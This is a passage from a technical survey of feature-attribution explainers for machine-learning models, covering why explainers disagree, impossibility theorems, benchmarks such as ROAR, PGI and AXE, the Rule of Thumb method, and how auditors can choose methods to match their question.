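In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners each compared five pairs of explanations of the neural network's predictions on COMPAS. They judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68 per cent of cases. The study used pairs chosen to cover various levels of agreement, so this figure does not show how common disagreement is.

When participants saw a disagreement between explanations, they said they would rely on KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the cases that involved it, and on Input×Gradient in only 7.0 per cent. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, 32 per cent concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition, and 23 per cent were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

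Intuition is a poor way to choose between conflicting explanations. Someone who always prefers the explanation they expected will never discover that a model relies on something unexpected, such as the snow behind a husky in a photo.

Krishna and colleagues also report that in 86 per cent of responses, people either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements. The percentage is based on 14 people who had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite algorithm, and five had no method. The other two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model.

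### Six explanations of one prediction

Krishna and colleagues suggest that as models become more complex, explainers may make different errors. The example model is simple enough that every explanation can be calculated exactly, and the explainers still disagree. All the results below are for the input (3, 1), where the output is 6.

| Explainer | x1 | x2 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | 6 | How fast does the output change as this feature starts to rise? |
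| Input×Gradient | −3 | 6 | How much would this feature contribute if its present slope held all the way from zero? |
| Occlusion | 6 | 3 | How far does the output fall if this feature alone becomes zero? |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 4 | 2 | How much of the output builds up through this feature as both rise from zero in proportion? |
| SHAP from zero | 4.5 | 1.5 | How much does switching this feature on add, averaged over both orders? |
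| SHAP from the uniform background | 1.5 | −5/6 | How much does learning this feature's value change the expected output, averaged over both orders? |

In the first two rows, the first sign is negative and the second is positive. Both signs are positive in the next three rows, and in the last row the first is positive and the second is negative. The gradient and SHAP with the uniform background have a sign agreement of zero, although both are correct.

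A user deciding what to change needs to know that raising x1 by one lowers the output by 2, and that raising x2 by one increases it by 9. Only the gradient and Input×Gradient have the right signs for both changes. But these two explainers are a poor choice for a user who wants to know why the output is 6 rather than 0, because they suggest that x1 held the output down.

Sarpong and Commey trace such disagreements to five choices that researchers often leave unstated: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference, the path from the reference to the input, the neighbourhood, and the quantity that a method such as LRP passes backwards. They think asking which explanation is correct is usually meaningless until the user has made these choices.

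### Explainers as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, reduced the choices to two for a group of eight explainers. They showed that each one fits a linear model g to the original model f around the input, by minimising

average of ℓ(f, g) over the altered inputs in a neighbourhood

The explainers differ only in the neighbourhood and in the loss ℓ, which measures how badly g matches f. Some losses compare the outputs of f and g, and others compare their slopes.

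| Explainer | Altered inputs | What g must match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added to the input | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added to the input | Slopes |
| Gradient | The same noise, shrinking to nothing | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | All features multiplied by one random number between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Input×Gradient | The same, with the number close to 1 | Slopes |
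| LIME | Features switched on and off, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched on and off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature switched off at a time | Outputs |

C-LIME is the version of LIME without bins that Agarwal and colleagues studied. The baseline throughout is zero.

The results for slopes follow from the fact that the mean of a set of numbers is the number with the smallest average squared distance from them. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so its slopes best match those of f over the noisy copies when they equal the average of f's slopes, which is what SmoothGrad computes.

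For Integrated Gradients, let α be the random number that multiplies the features. As feature i's own multiplier changes, the output changes at the rate xi·∂f/∂xi. Averaging this rate over α from 0 to 1 gives the Integrated Gradients formula with a zero baseline.

Some popular explainers do not fit the scheme, including DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation.

### No explanation is best in every neighbourhood

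Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest maximum error that any linear model can achieve in approximating f over all possible inputs. A linear explanation, however well it fits f in one neighbourhood, has a maximum error of at least d in some other neighbourhood.

By the definition of d, every linear model has an error of at least d at some input, so any neighbourhood that contains that input proves the result. In the example model, the gradient gives the approximation 6 − (x1 − 3) + 6·(x2 − 1). At (3.1, 1) it predicts 5.9, and the true output is 5.89. At (0, 0) it predicts 3, and the true output is 0. Integrated Gradients gives the approximation (4/3)·x1 + 2·x2, which is exact at (0, 0). But from (3, 1) to (3.1, 1) it predicts a rise from 6 to 6.13, while the true output falls from 6 to 5.89.

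The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the bad neighbourhood may be far from the explained input or contain only impossible cases, and a user may not care about either. In practice, the theorem means that a user has to choose a neighbourhood before choosing an explainer.

If f is linear, d is zero and one explanation can be exact everywhere. Han and colleagues recommend explainers that recover the model's weights in this case. For continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME recover them. The other five return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, although the researchers show how to modify Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient to recover the weights alone. For features that are either on or off, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion.

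This principle favours slopes from the start. Someone who wants to know why the lender's score was below average needs contributions, which an explainer that returned the formula's weights would not provide.

They also argue that, whatever the user's goal, methods that only switch features on and off can miss what happens in between. For example, the function sin(2π·x) is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, so switching x between those values suggests that x has no effect.

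The researchers tested the theorem on a neural network that predicted life expectancy from 20 features of a country. For each of 100 predictions, they altered the features that an explainer ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed. A smaller change meant a better explainer. When they replaced those features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A benchmark that deletes features therefore favours explainers that also delete features, or that measure contributions relative to an input with the features deleted.

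*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) changes the model instead of the explainer. It makes agreement between explainers one of the goals of training, so developers can control how much disagreement remains. This may spare users some confusion, but two explainers can agree without answering the question the user needs answered.

### Two models with the same explanation

Users often want to know whether raising a feature would raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) shows that a feature's contribution may give no information about this. The paper proves that any explainer satisfying completeness and linearity can fail to beat random guessing about a model's behaviour if the class of possible models is moderately rich, as neural networks easily are. Its main examples of such explainers are Integrated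 Gradients and SHAP.

The idea of the proof is to find two models that have the same explanation but behave in opposite ways near the input. The example model can serve as one of them. To build the other, take a function of x1 alone:

w(x1) = (2/3)·x1·(x1 − 3)

This function is zero at the baseline, x1 = 0, and at the explained value, x1 = 3. By completeness, its contributions add up to zero. It does not involve x2, so x2 gets nothing and x1 must get zero as well. By linearity, adding w to the example model leaves all the contributions unchanged. But w has a slope of +2 at x1 = 3, so it changes the slope for x1 from −1 to +1. The new model is

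f + w = 2·x1 − x1²/3 + x1·x2²

| | f | f + w |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (3, 1) | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |
| SHAP from zero | (4.5, 1.5) | (4.5, 1.5) |
| Slope for x1 | −1 | +1 |
| Output after raising x1 to 4 | 4 | 6.67 |

Someone who sees only the contributions cannot tell these models apart. Suppose that, on seeing (4, 2), they answer "raising x1 raises the output" with probability r. They are right with probability r for f + w and 1 − r for f. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever r is, so any rule that beats a coin toss on one model does worse than a coin toss on the other by the same amount.

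The slope can also change sign without changing the SHAP values when they are computed with a background distribution. The added function's value at x1 = 3 must then equal its average over the background. For the uniform background, 2·(x1 − 3) + (6/7)·(x1 − 3)² meets this condition. Adding it leaves the SHAP values at (1.5, −5/6) and changes the slope from −1 to +1.

An auditor also cannot conclude from a contribution of zero that a model is insensitive to a suspicious feature. If w were the whole model, x1 would have a contribution of zero at x1 = 3, even though the output depends only on x1 and is rising there.

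### What the theorem assumes

The argument requires a class of models rich enough to include the altered model. It fails for linear models, because a straight line that is zero at both 0 and 3 is zero everywhere. In a linear model, a contribution and its baseline are enough to recover the slope. The refused applicant's income was 15 thousand dollars below average and contributed −30 points, so the slope must be (−30)/(−15) = +2 points per thousand dollars.

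The proof also requires an explainer to give x1 all the credit for a function that depends only on x1. Interventional SHAP does this, but conditional SHAP may give some of the credit to a correlated feature, so the theorem does not cover it. This exemption is not an advantage, because crediting features that the model ignores makes conditional SHAP's signs harder to use for this purpose.

The theorem does not cover the gradient either, because the gradient does not satisfy completeness. Its sign is right for a small enough change, unless the slope is zero, but it can be wrong for a change of realistic size. LIME's on-off version and occlusion also lack completeness, but they cannot distinguish f from f + w either. With a zero baseline, they evaluate the model only at inputs where x1 is 0 or 3, and f and f + w have identical outputs there.

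The theorem describes the worst case. It shows that models with opposite behaviour can share an explanation, but not that training produces both kinds equally often. In practice, when a feature above its baseline has a positive contribution, the slope may well be positive too more often than not. How often depends on the model and the data, and cannot be inferred from the contribution alone.

The theorem concerns what a user can infer from explanations that satisfy completeness and linearity. Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP both satisfy these requirements. Surveys sometimes misdescribe the result. Sarpong and Commey, for example, summarise it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable.

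### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define exactly what they want to know, and then find out by running the model on suitable inputs. One extra run of each of the two models above is enough. When x1 is raised to 4, f outputs 4 and f + w outputs 6.67.

A user who cares about a range of changes can sample it with random queries. If at least 5 per cent of the changes in the range would raise the output, the chance that n random queries all miss them is at most 0.95ⁿ, which is below 5 per cent when n is 59. The number of queries needed does not depend on how many features the model has. The share of queries that raise the output estimates how common such changes are.

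A finite number of queries can miss a narrow spike in the output unless the user knows that the model is smooth. Changing one feature may also create an impossible input, and the results describe the model rather than the world.

Contributions can still help in choosing what to query. A model with thousands of features has too many possible changes to try them all, so it is reasonable to start with the features that have large contributions. Querying the model then shows the direction of each effect.

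### Replies and further impossibility results

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by examining how much an explanation narrows the set of models a user should consider possible. Common explanations are not informative under weak or no assumptions, but they become informative if the user already knows that the model is simple or robust. The paper conjectures that only simple models have useful local explanations at every input.

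Such knowledge can help a user interpret Integrated Gradients. In the example model, x1 contributes 4 over a distance of 3, so the average slope in x1 along the path is 4/3. If a user knew that this slope varied by less than 4/3 along the path, it would have to be positive at the end. In fact it varies by 5, from 4 down to −1, so the positive average does not guarantee a positive slope at the end.

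*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls Bilodeau and colleagues' result unsurprising, because nobody expects a linear explanation to capture a highly nonlinear model. It argues that the situation is worse, and proves that one number per feature is inadequate even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features.

The product x1·x2·x3 illustrates the difficulty. At (1, 1, 1) it equals 1, and setting any one, two or all three of the features to zero lowers it by 1. Assigning each feature a contribution of 1/3 would suggest drops of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes giving one number to a group of features instead. This suits features that act together, but the group's number does not show the direction of each feature's effect.

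*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) disputes the axioms themselves, rejecting completeness as too restrictive and keeping only linearity. It first chooses explanations for indicator functions, which equal 1 inside a region and 0 outside it. Sums of these functions can approximate any continuous model on a bounded range, so adding up their explanations gives an explanation for the model. Because the method doesn't require completeness, Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not necessarily apply to it, but that alone does not make its signs a reliable guide to any particular change.

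*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) identifies a different obstacle, which appears when equally good models rank correlated features differently. Suppose x1 and x2 are nearly identical. Training might produce a model that relies mostly on x1, or an equally accurate one that relies mostly on x2. A faithful ranking must put first the feature each model relies on more, but a stable ranking must be the same for both models. A ranking therefore can't be both faithful and stable if it must also be complete, meaning it orders every pair of features. The proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it in the proof language Lean.

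The paper's remedy, DASH, averages the explanations of many models, which gives strongly correlated features roughly equal importance. This is sensible for a scientist asking which features matter in general, but less useful to an applicant rejected by a single model, because that model may well use one of the features and ignore the other.

### The Lorenz-63 experiment

Most tests of explainers have no known correct explanation to compare against. In 2022, Mamalakis and colleagues created a test that did, by training a network to judge whether circular or square frames covered more of an image. Compared with a blank image, every pixel in a circular frame should count towards "circles" and every pixel in a square frame should count against it. The network classified about 99 per cent of test images correctly, so it was reasonable to expect explanations close to this pattern. Some explainers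 could not distinguish positive contributions from negative ones.

That answer is correct only for contributions measured from a blank image. In 2026 Higgs and colleagues instead gave each family of explainers its own reference. They used a simplified model of convection that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963, known as Lorenz-63. Three variables change over time according to known equations:

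dx/dt = 10·(y − x)

dy/dt = x·(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = x·y − (8/3)·z

The system never repeats. Its path through space traces two lobes, like a butterfly's wings, and crosses between them at irregular intervals. Near the crossing region, a tiny disturbance can determine which lobe comes next.

The researchers trained a neural network to take the three variables and predict their values 0.25 time units later. It explained 99.99 per cent of the variance in test data. They then calculated the exact slopes of the true forecast from the equations and used them as the reference for the gradient. They also put these slopes into the formulas for Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients to get a reference for each kind of contribution.

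They compared seven explainers and the three references at 500 points. With three inputs and three outputs, each method produced 4,500 signed numbers. The methods fell into three groups, each containing the reference designed for it:

- the gradient
- Input×Gradient and three versions of LRP, whose formulas fix any baseline
- Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values, for which the user chooses the baseline

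The table gives some of the correlations, with the signs kept and with the signs removed.

| Comparison | Signed | Unsigned |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient and LRP with the ε-rule or γ-rule | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Input×Gradient and LRP with the α1β0 rule | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The gradient's group and Input×Gradient's group | −0.08 to 0.02 | up to 0.35 |

Slopes and Input×Gradient's contributions were almost unrelated when compared with their signs, but looked moderately similar when the signs were removed. Comparing unsigned heatmaps can therefore hide much of the disagreement. α1β0 may fit its own group so poorly because it discards negative contributions, whereas the γ-rule keeps them and gives extra weight to positive ones.

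Higgs and colleagues also counted how often the signs matched, leaving out the weakest quarter of the reference values. Explainers matched the signs of their own group's reference in 90 to 100 per cent of cases, and those of a mismatched reference in 65 to 76 per cent. Chance would give about 50 per cent. In this system, a user who mistakes one kind of sign for another would therefore be wrong in roughly a quarter to a third of cases.

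The network's explanations were closest to the physics in the unstable region between the lobes, where its forecasts were worst. The researchers measured instability by how unevenly the equations stretch small disturbances in different directions. As this unevenness rose, six of the seven explainers had smaller errors relative to their own references (rank correlations of −0.46 to −0.80). Forecast errors rose slightly, with a correlation of 0.23.

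A likely reason is that small errors barely grow inside the lobes, so a network can have the wrong slopes there and still forecast well. Near the crossing region, wrong slopes would soon produce wrong forecasts, so training is more likely to correct them.

The gradient of a network is exact, so where it differs from the physical slopes, the network has learned the wrong slopes. Its sign still shows how the network will respond to a small change, but may not match how the atmosphere would respond. A scientist studying the atmosphere therefore needs independent evidence, and most real systems have no exact equations to provide it.

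## From 2018: predictiveness as an alternative to sensitivity

Most of the explainers described so far change a model's inputs and measure how its output responds. Under a rival definition, a feature is important if knowing its value makes the output easier to guess. Suppose a hospital's model ranks patients by urgency from their blood pressure and temperature. How they arrived is not an input, but knowing that a patient came by ambulance still helps someone guess the model's output. Arrival by ambulance is therefore predictive of the output, although the output is not sensitive to it.

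The two ideas overlap. A first-order Sobol index, for example, measures predictiveness over a whole range of inputs. For single predictions, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, proposed that a feature's importance should be proportional to how imprecise the prediction would be without its value:

importance of xi ∝ average of loss(f(x), f(x with xi replaced))

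For the example model over its usual ranges, with squared error as the loss, the averages are about 4.5 for x1 and 13.8 for x2. These averages are unsigned, and they depend on whether the replacement values take the other features into account. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez describe this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data".

### Removing pixels and retraining

When a test alters the top-ranked pixels of an image, as in the LRP experiments, the network's score may fall only because the image looks strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by training new networks on the altered images. Their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), has four steps:

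1. Explain the original network's output for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If the explainer has found the informative pixels, removing them should sharply reduce accuracy. For comparison, the researchers also removed random pixels and pixels chosen by an edge detector.

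Retraining restored most of the lost accuracy. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the original network was right 76.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed 90 per cent of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but networks trained on such images reached 63.5 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the original network failed mostly because the images looked unfamiliar.

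The table shows the retrained networks' accuracy on photographs of food and birds with 90 per cent of the pixels removed. Lower accuracy indicates a better explainer.

| Pixels removed | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Gradient | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.9% | 60.3% |
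| SmoothGrad | 83.1% | 65.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad | 15.7% | 9.2% |

The four standard explainers did worse than random choice. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients.

The poor result comes partly from the treatment of signs. The standard explainers' rankings used signed values, so a pixel with a gradient of −6 ranked below one with a gradient of 0. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values before ranking them, which gives the same ranking as ignoring the signs, the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients became slightly better than random. The treatment of signs doesn't explain most of the lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, and the researchers left the reason to future work.

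A method can do well on ROAR and still be unsuitable for other purposes. VarGrad, for example, would give no importance to any feature in the lender's formula, because the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere and so has zero variance.

### Objections to ROAR

The retrained network is a different model from the one that produced the explanation. ROAR therefore measures how much information the removed pixels held about the correct label, whether or not the original network used it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original network too.

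Redundancy causes the opposite failure. If two features carry the same information, removing one changes nothing, because the new model learns to use the other. The researchers recommend removing features in several stages and looking for a sudden drop.

The shape of the removed region can also reveal information. If an explainer marks exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped patch of plain colour, which a new network can learn to recognise.

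Smooth maps may have an unfair advantage. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing one method's maps was enough to raise its score to match the best in a test on small photographs. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps.

The test also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets, some of which kept the top pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared only eight methods, but this still took 120 training runs, so it used small images instead of ImageNet.

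### Prediction gaps

Tests that keep the original model need much less computation. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, built a benchmark for explanations of tabular data that includes two such scores. The prediction gap on important features, PGI, adds random noise to the n features that an explanation ranks highest:

PGI = average of |f(x) − f(x with noise in the top n features)|

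A high PGI is good. PGU adds noise to the unimportant features instead, and a low PGU is good. *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (2024) describes the usual noise as Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ for every feature.

For the example model at (3, 1), with σ = 0.1 and n = 1, PGI is about 0.48 for any explanation that ranks x2 first, as the gradient does, and 0.08 for any that ranks x1 first, as Integrated Gradients does. The gradient therefore scores about six times as high. If the test sets the top feature to zero instead of adding noise, the output changes by 6 for x1 and only 3 for x2, so Integrated Gradients scores higher.

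In 2025, Rawal and colleagues turned this observation into a general argument. Many tests treat an explanation e as the slopes of a linear model and measure its error over a set of altered inputs z:

error = average of (f(z) − f(x) − e·(z − x))²

For any choice of altered inputs, there is an explainer that computes e by minimising this error, so it must score best on the test. If the inputs are altered with Gaussian noise, that explainer is LIME without bins.

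For the example model with σ = 0.4, LIME without bins gives (−0.84, 6), with an error of 0.73. Integrated Gradients gives (4, 2), with an error of 7.03, which is worse than the 6.60 for an explanation of (0, 0). The test penalises Integrated Gradients because it treats contributions as slopes, which the method is not meant to measure.

The argument holds exactly for this squared error but more loosely for PGI, which uses only the ranking of the features. PGI still gives better scores to explainers whose rankings reflect small changes around the input.

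OpenXAI also has scores for logistic regression that compare each explanation with the model's weights. Rawal and colleagues object that this makes the same explanation ideal for every input. The scores also count correct contributions as errors. In the lender's formula, income has a weight of +2 but contributed −30 points for the refused applicant, so an explainer that reported −30 would score lower because its sign differs from the weight's.

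Other tests can conflict even when they use the same model and the same deletions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for several common scores, including sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency measures whether the highlighted features are enough to keep the prediction, and comprehensiveness measures whether deleting them destroys it. In the photograph of two dogs, highlighting only one dog scores well on sufficiency, because one dog is enough for the prediction, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the other dog remains.

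### AXE

Rawal and colleagues wanted a score that uses no artificial inputs and no supposedly correct explanation. Their method, AXE, tests whether the features an explanation ranks highest are enough to guess the model's output from its outputs for other real cases. For a model that chooses between two classes, it works as follows:

1. Take the n features with the largest numbers in the explanation, ignoring signs.
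2. Find the k cases in the dataset that are closest to the explained case on those features alone.
3. Guess the model's output from its outputs for those k cases.
4. Repeat for every explanation in the dataset, and report how often the guess is right.

The paper illustrates this with a model that outputs 1 whenever x1 is positive, regardless of x2. The data form four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the explained input is (2, 2). If an explanation ranks x1 first, the nearest cases on x1 all have an output of 1, so the guess is right and the score is about 1. If it ranks x2 first, the nearest cases on x2 come from both upper clusters, so half of them have an output of 1 and the score is about 0.5.

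PGI is zero for both explanations until the noise is wide enough to push x1 below zero. By then, many of the altered inputs are off-manifold because they lie between the clusters, where there are no data.

Rawal and colleagues also scored four explanations of one diabetes prediction, using the top four features and five neighbours:

| Explainer | AXE score |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.4 |
| LIME | 0.6 |
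| Integrated Gradients | 0.8 |
| SHAP | 1.0 |

Each of the five neighbours accounts for 0.2 of the score, so this ranking of the explainers for a single patient is fragile. The score also ignores signs, so it cannot show whether SHAP or Integrated Gradients has the right sign for body mass index.

The stronger evidence comes from the deceptive models of Slack and colleagues, which use race or gender to decide real cases but behave harmlessly on artificial inputs. Rawal and colleagues constructed correct explanations, which ranked the sensitive feature first, and misleading ones, which ranked an irrelevant feature first. They then checked whether each score rated the correct explanations higher.

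| Score | Failures in 10 experiments |
|---|---|
| AXE | 0 |
| PGI | 3 |
| PGU | 7 |

AXE scored the correct explanations at least 0.955 and the misleading ones at most 0.765. In one of its failures, on German Credit, PGI scored the explanations that named gender 0.032 and those that named the irrelevant feature 0.148. PGI and PGU query the model on artificial inputs, as LIME and SHAP do, so the same deception can work on them.

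These models are an easy case for AXE because on real data the sensitive feature alone determines every decision. If a misleading explanation named a close proxy for race instead of an irrelevant feature, it could score nearly as high as the correct explanation.

### Rule of Thumb

AXE evaluates explanations that other methods produce. Rule of Thumb, which Rawal and colleagues published in 2026, produces its own. It fits one simple model to a collection of predictions that the original model has already made. Each feature j has a function gj, and the estimate of the output adds up the functions of whichever features are known:

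f(x) ≈ F(G + Σ gj(xj)), over the features in a set J

G is a constant, the best estimate when no features are known. F leaves the sum unchanged when the output is a number and converts it to a probability when the output is a class. The explanation is the list of values gj(xj), and a positive value means that learning that feature's value should raise the estimate.

The estimate should be as good as possible for every set J, from no features to all of them. During training, the method therefore includes each feature with probability p and hides it otherwise. This technique, known as dropout, means that each function has to be useful when some of the others are missing.

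When the features are independent, the loss is squared error and each gj can have any shape, the best gj are the single-feature parts of the functional ANOVA decomposition. For the example model, the explanation of (3, 1) is therefore (5/3, −2/3). SHAP with the same uniform background gives (1.5, −5/6). The two differ only because SHAP also divides the interaction between the features, whereas Rule of Thumb leaves it out and so doesn't satisfy completeness. If each gj must be a straight line, the explanation becomes (4/3, 0), where the second value is 0 because x2 has its average value.

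Leaving out interactions can hide important features. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two coin flips is heads. Neither flip alone helps predict the output, so Rule of Thumb gives both a score of zero, even though changing either flip always reverses the output.

The method needs no new queries to the model, so it works on recorded decisions and on models that return only "yes" or "no". An explanation can also include information that the model never received. Rawal and colleagues used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, to select CVs for an IT job, then added race, gender and political orientation to the features in the explanation and found that all three had negligible importance.

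### Court judgments

The largest speed test used a language model that predicts the outcomes of appeals in Indian courts. Law students had marked the passages they thought responsible for each judgment. Rawal and colleagues fitted Rule of Thumb to the model's predictions for 401 cases and explained 101 others. They scored each explainer by how well its numbers separated the marked passages from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and chance averages 0.5.

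| Explainer | Agreement with the law students |
|---|---|
| Rule of Thumb | 0.77 |
| SHAP | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.62 |
| Random numbers | 0.47 |

The lead over SHAP is small, and on another measure of agreement it shrinks to 0.77 against 0.76. More importantly, agreement with human annotators does not measure faithfulness, because the students explained the court's decision rather than the language model's prediction. If the model relied on a stock phrase that no lawyer would consider relevant, a faithful explanation would highlight that phrase and score badly. The researchers kept only cases that the model predicted correctly, but this doesn't solve the problem, since a model can be right for the wrong reasons. Rawal and colleagues themselves note that a high score does not necessarily mean a better explanation.

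The difference in speed is much clearer. Without a graphics processor, Rule of Thumb took 1,160 seconds for its first explanation and less than 0.1 milliseconds for each later one, while SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per explanation. For all 101 cases, that is about 19 minutes for Rule of Thumb and 37 hours for SHAP.

### Amazon's product rankings

In 2021, the news organisation The Markup investigated whether Amazon favours its own products in search results. It could not run Amazon's system on invented products, so it collected real search results and trained a random forest to predict which of two products ranked higher. When auditors can't query the original model, they often explain a substitute like this one, called a mimic.

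Rawal and colleagues trained four more mimics on the same data. All five had similar accuracy, but they relied on the features to different degrees. The table shows each feature's share of the total feature importance in a mimic, calculated from the mimic's internal structure.

| Mimic | Accuracy | Amazon brand | Sold by Amazon | Reviews | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Markup's forest | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
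| Default forest | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

In the default forest, a column of random numbers counted almost as much as the brand. SHAP's explanations also varied from mimic to mimic, so Amazon could dismiss an awkward finding as a peculiarity of the auditor's chosen mimic.

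Rule of Thumb usually ranked the Amazon brand first and often ranked "sold by Amazon" second. Two of the logistic regressions in Rawal and colleagues' table also rank "sold by Amazon" second, although they present this finding as something the mimics had hidden. Rule of Thumb is itself a simple model fitted directly to Amazon's rankings, so it is more like a mimic than their comparison suggests, and its results also depend on the form of its functions.

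The finding is a reason to investigate further, but it does not prove that Amazon's system uses the seller's identity, because products sold by Amazon may differ from others in ways the data don't record.

### Models built to deceive

Rawal and colleagues also applied Rule of Thumb to deceptive models like those in the AXE experiments. In six of ten experiments, it ranked the sensitive feature first for every case. In the other four, all on Communities and Crime, it did so for 89.5 to 91 per cent of cases. LIME and SHAP, each tested on models designed to fool it, ranked the sensitive feature first for no more than 4 per cent of cases in nine of the experiments and 35 per cent in the tenth.

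Rule of Thumb resists this attack because it never runs the model on an artificial input. However, it depends on the records an auditor receives, and a dishonest owner could hand over a selection of decisions in which race and outcome appear unrelated.

AXE and Rule of Thumb share two authors, Kaivalya Rawal and Chris Russell, and a definition of importance. Because they share that definition, a high AXE score for Rule of Thumb would be weak evidence that its explanations are good. A high PGI is weak evidence for LIME for the same reason.

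### When one feature copies another

Sensitivity and predictiveness differ most clearly when a model does not use a feature that duplicates one it does use, as in the earlier model f = x1, where x2 is an exact copy of x1. Each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the input to explain is again (1, 1).

Changing x2 never affects the output, so sensitivity gives it zero. But anyone who knows x2 can predict the output perfectly. For Rule of Thumb with straight-line functions and squared error, the estimate when both features are known is

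1/2 + w1·(x1 − 1/2) + w2·(x2 − 1/2)

When a feature is hidden, its term disappears. Minimising the average error gives w1 = 1 − p·w2 and w2 = 1 − p·w1, so both weights are 1/(1 + p). If p is 1/2, each weight is 2/3 and each feature gets 1/3.

| Explainer | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Interventional SHAP | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Rule of Thumb, p = 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

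Dropout makes the equal split the only solution, because each feature must be useful when the other is hidden. Without dropout, only the sum of the two weights would matter, and the method could give all the credit to either feature.

AXE cannot separate the two features either. The nearest cases on x1 are also the nearest on x2, so an explanation that gives x2 all the credit gets a perfect score. No collection of real decisions can show which feature the model uses, because the two never differ in them. A single query at the artificial point (1, 0) shows that the model must be using x1, because the output is 1.

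### Choosing by the audit question

| Audit question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the model use the gender field? | Sensitivity: change the field and run the model again |
| What could this applicant change to get a loan? | Sensitivity, tested with realistic changes |
| Can an outsider guess decisions from gender, even if the model has no gender field? | Predictiveness of gender |
| Which facts help staff anticipate the model's decisions in ordinary cases? | Predictiveness |
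| What patterns appear in past decisions when the model is unavailable? | Predictiveness |

The last situation is common. Rawal and colleagues point out that Article 74(12) of the EU's AI Act gives market surveillance authorities access to the datasets used to develop a high-risk system, but normally does not give them the right to run the system on new inputs.

An auditor checking for discrimination may need to measure both sensitivity and predictiveness. If a lender's model uses postcodes but not ethnicity, its sensitivity to ethnicity is necessarily zero. High predictiveness for ethnicity would show that its decisions still differ by ethnicity, and the auditor could then change the postcode and rerun the model to test whether postcodes are responsible.

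Scientists often use explanations to learn about the data instead of the model. In a search of 1,151 articles, Rawal and colleagues found 56 that used explanations to propose scientific hypotheses, 39 of them with SHAP. They then altered a diabetes dataset so that age was uncorrelated with the disease. Rule of Thumb gave age almost no importance, while SHAP and LIME gave it some. SHAP may still have been right about how the model responded to the age column, but it would be a mistake to treat that response as a discovery about diabetes.

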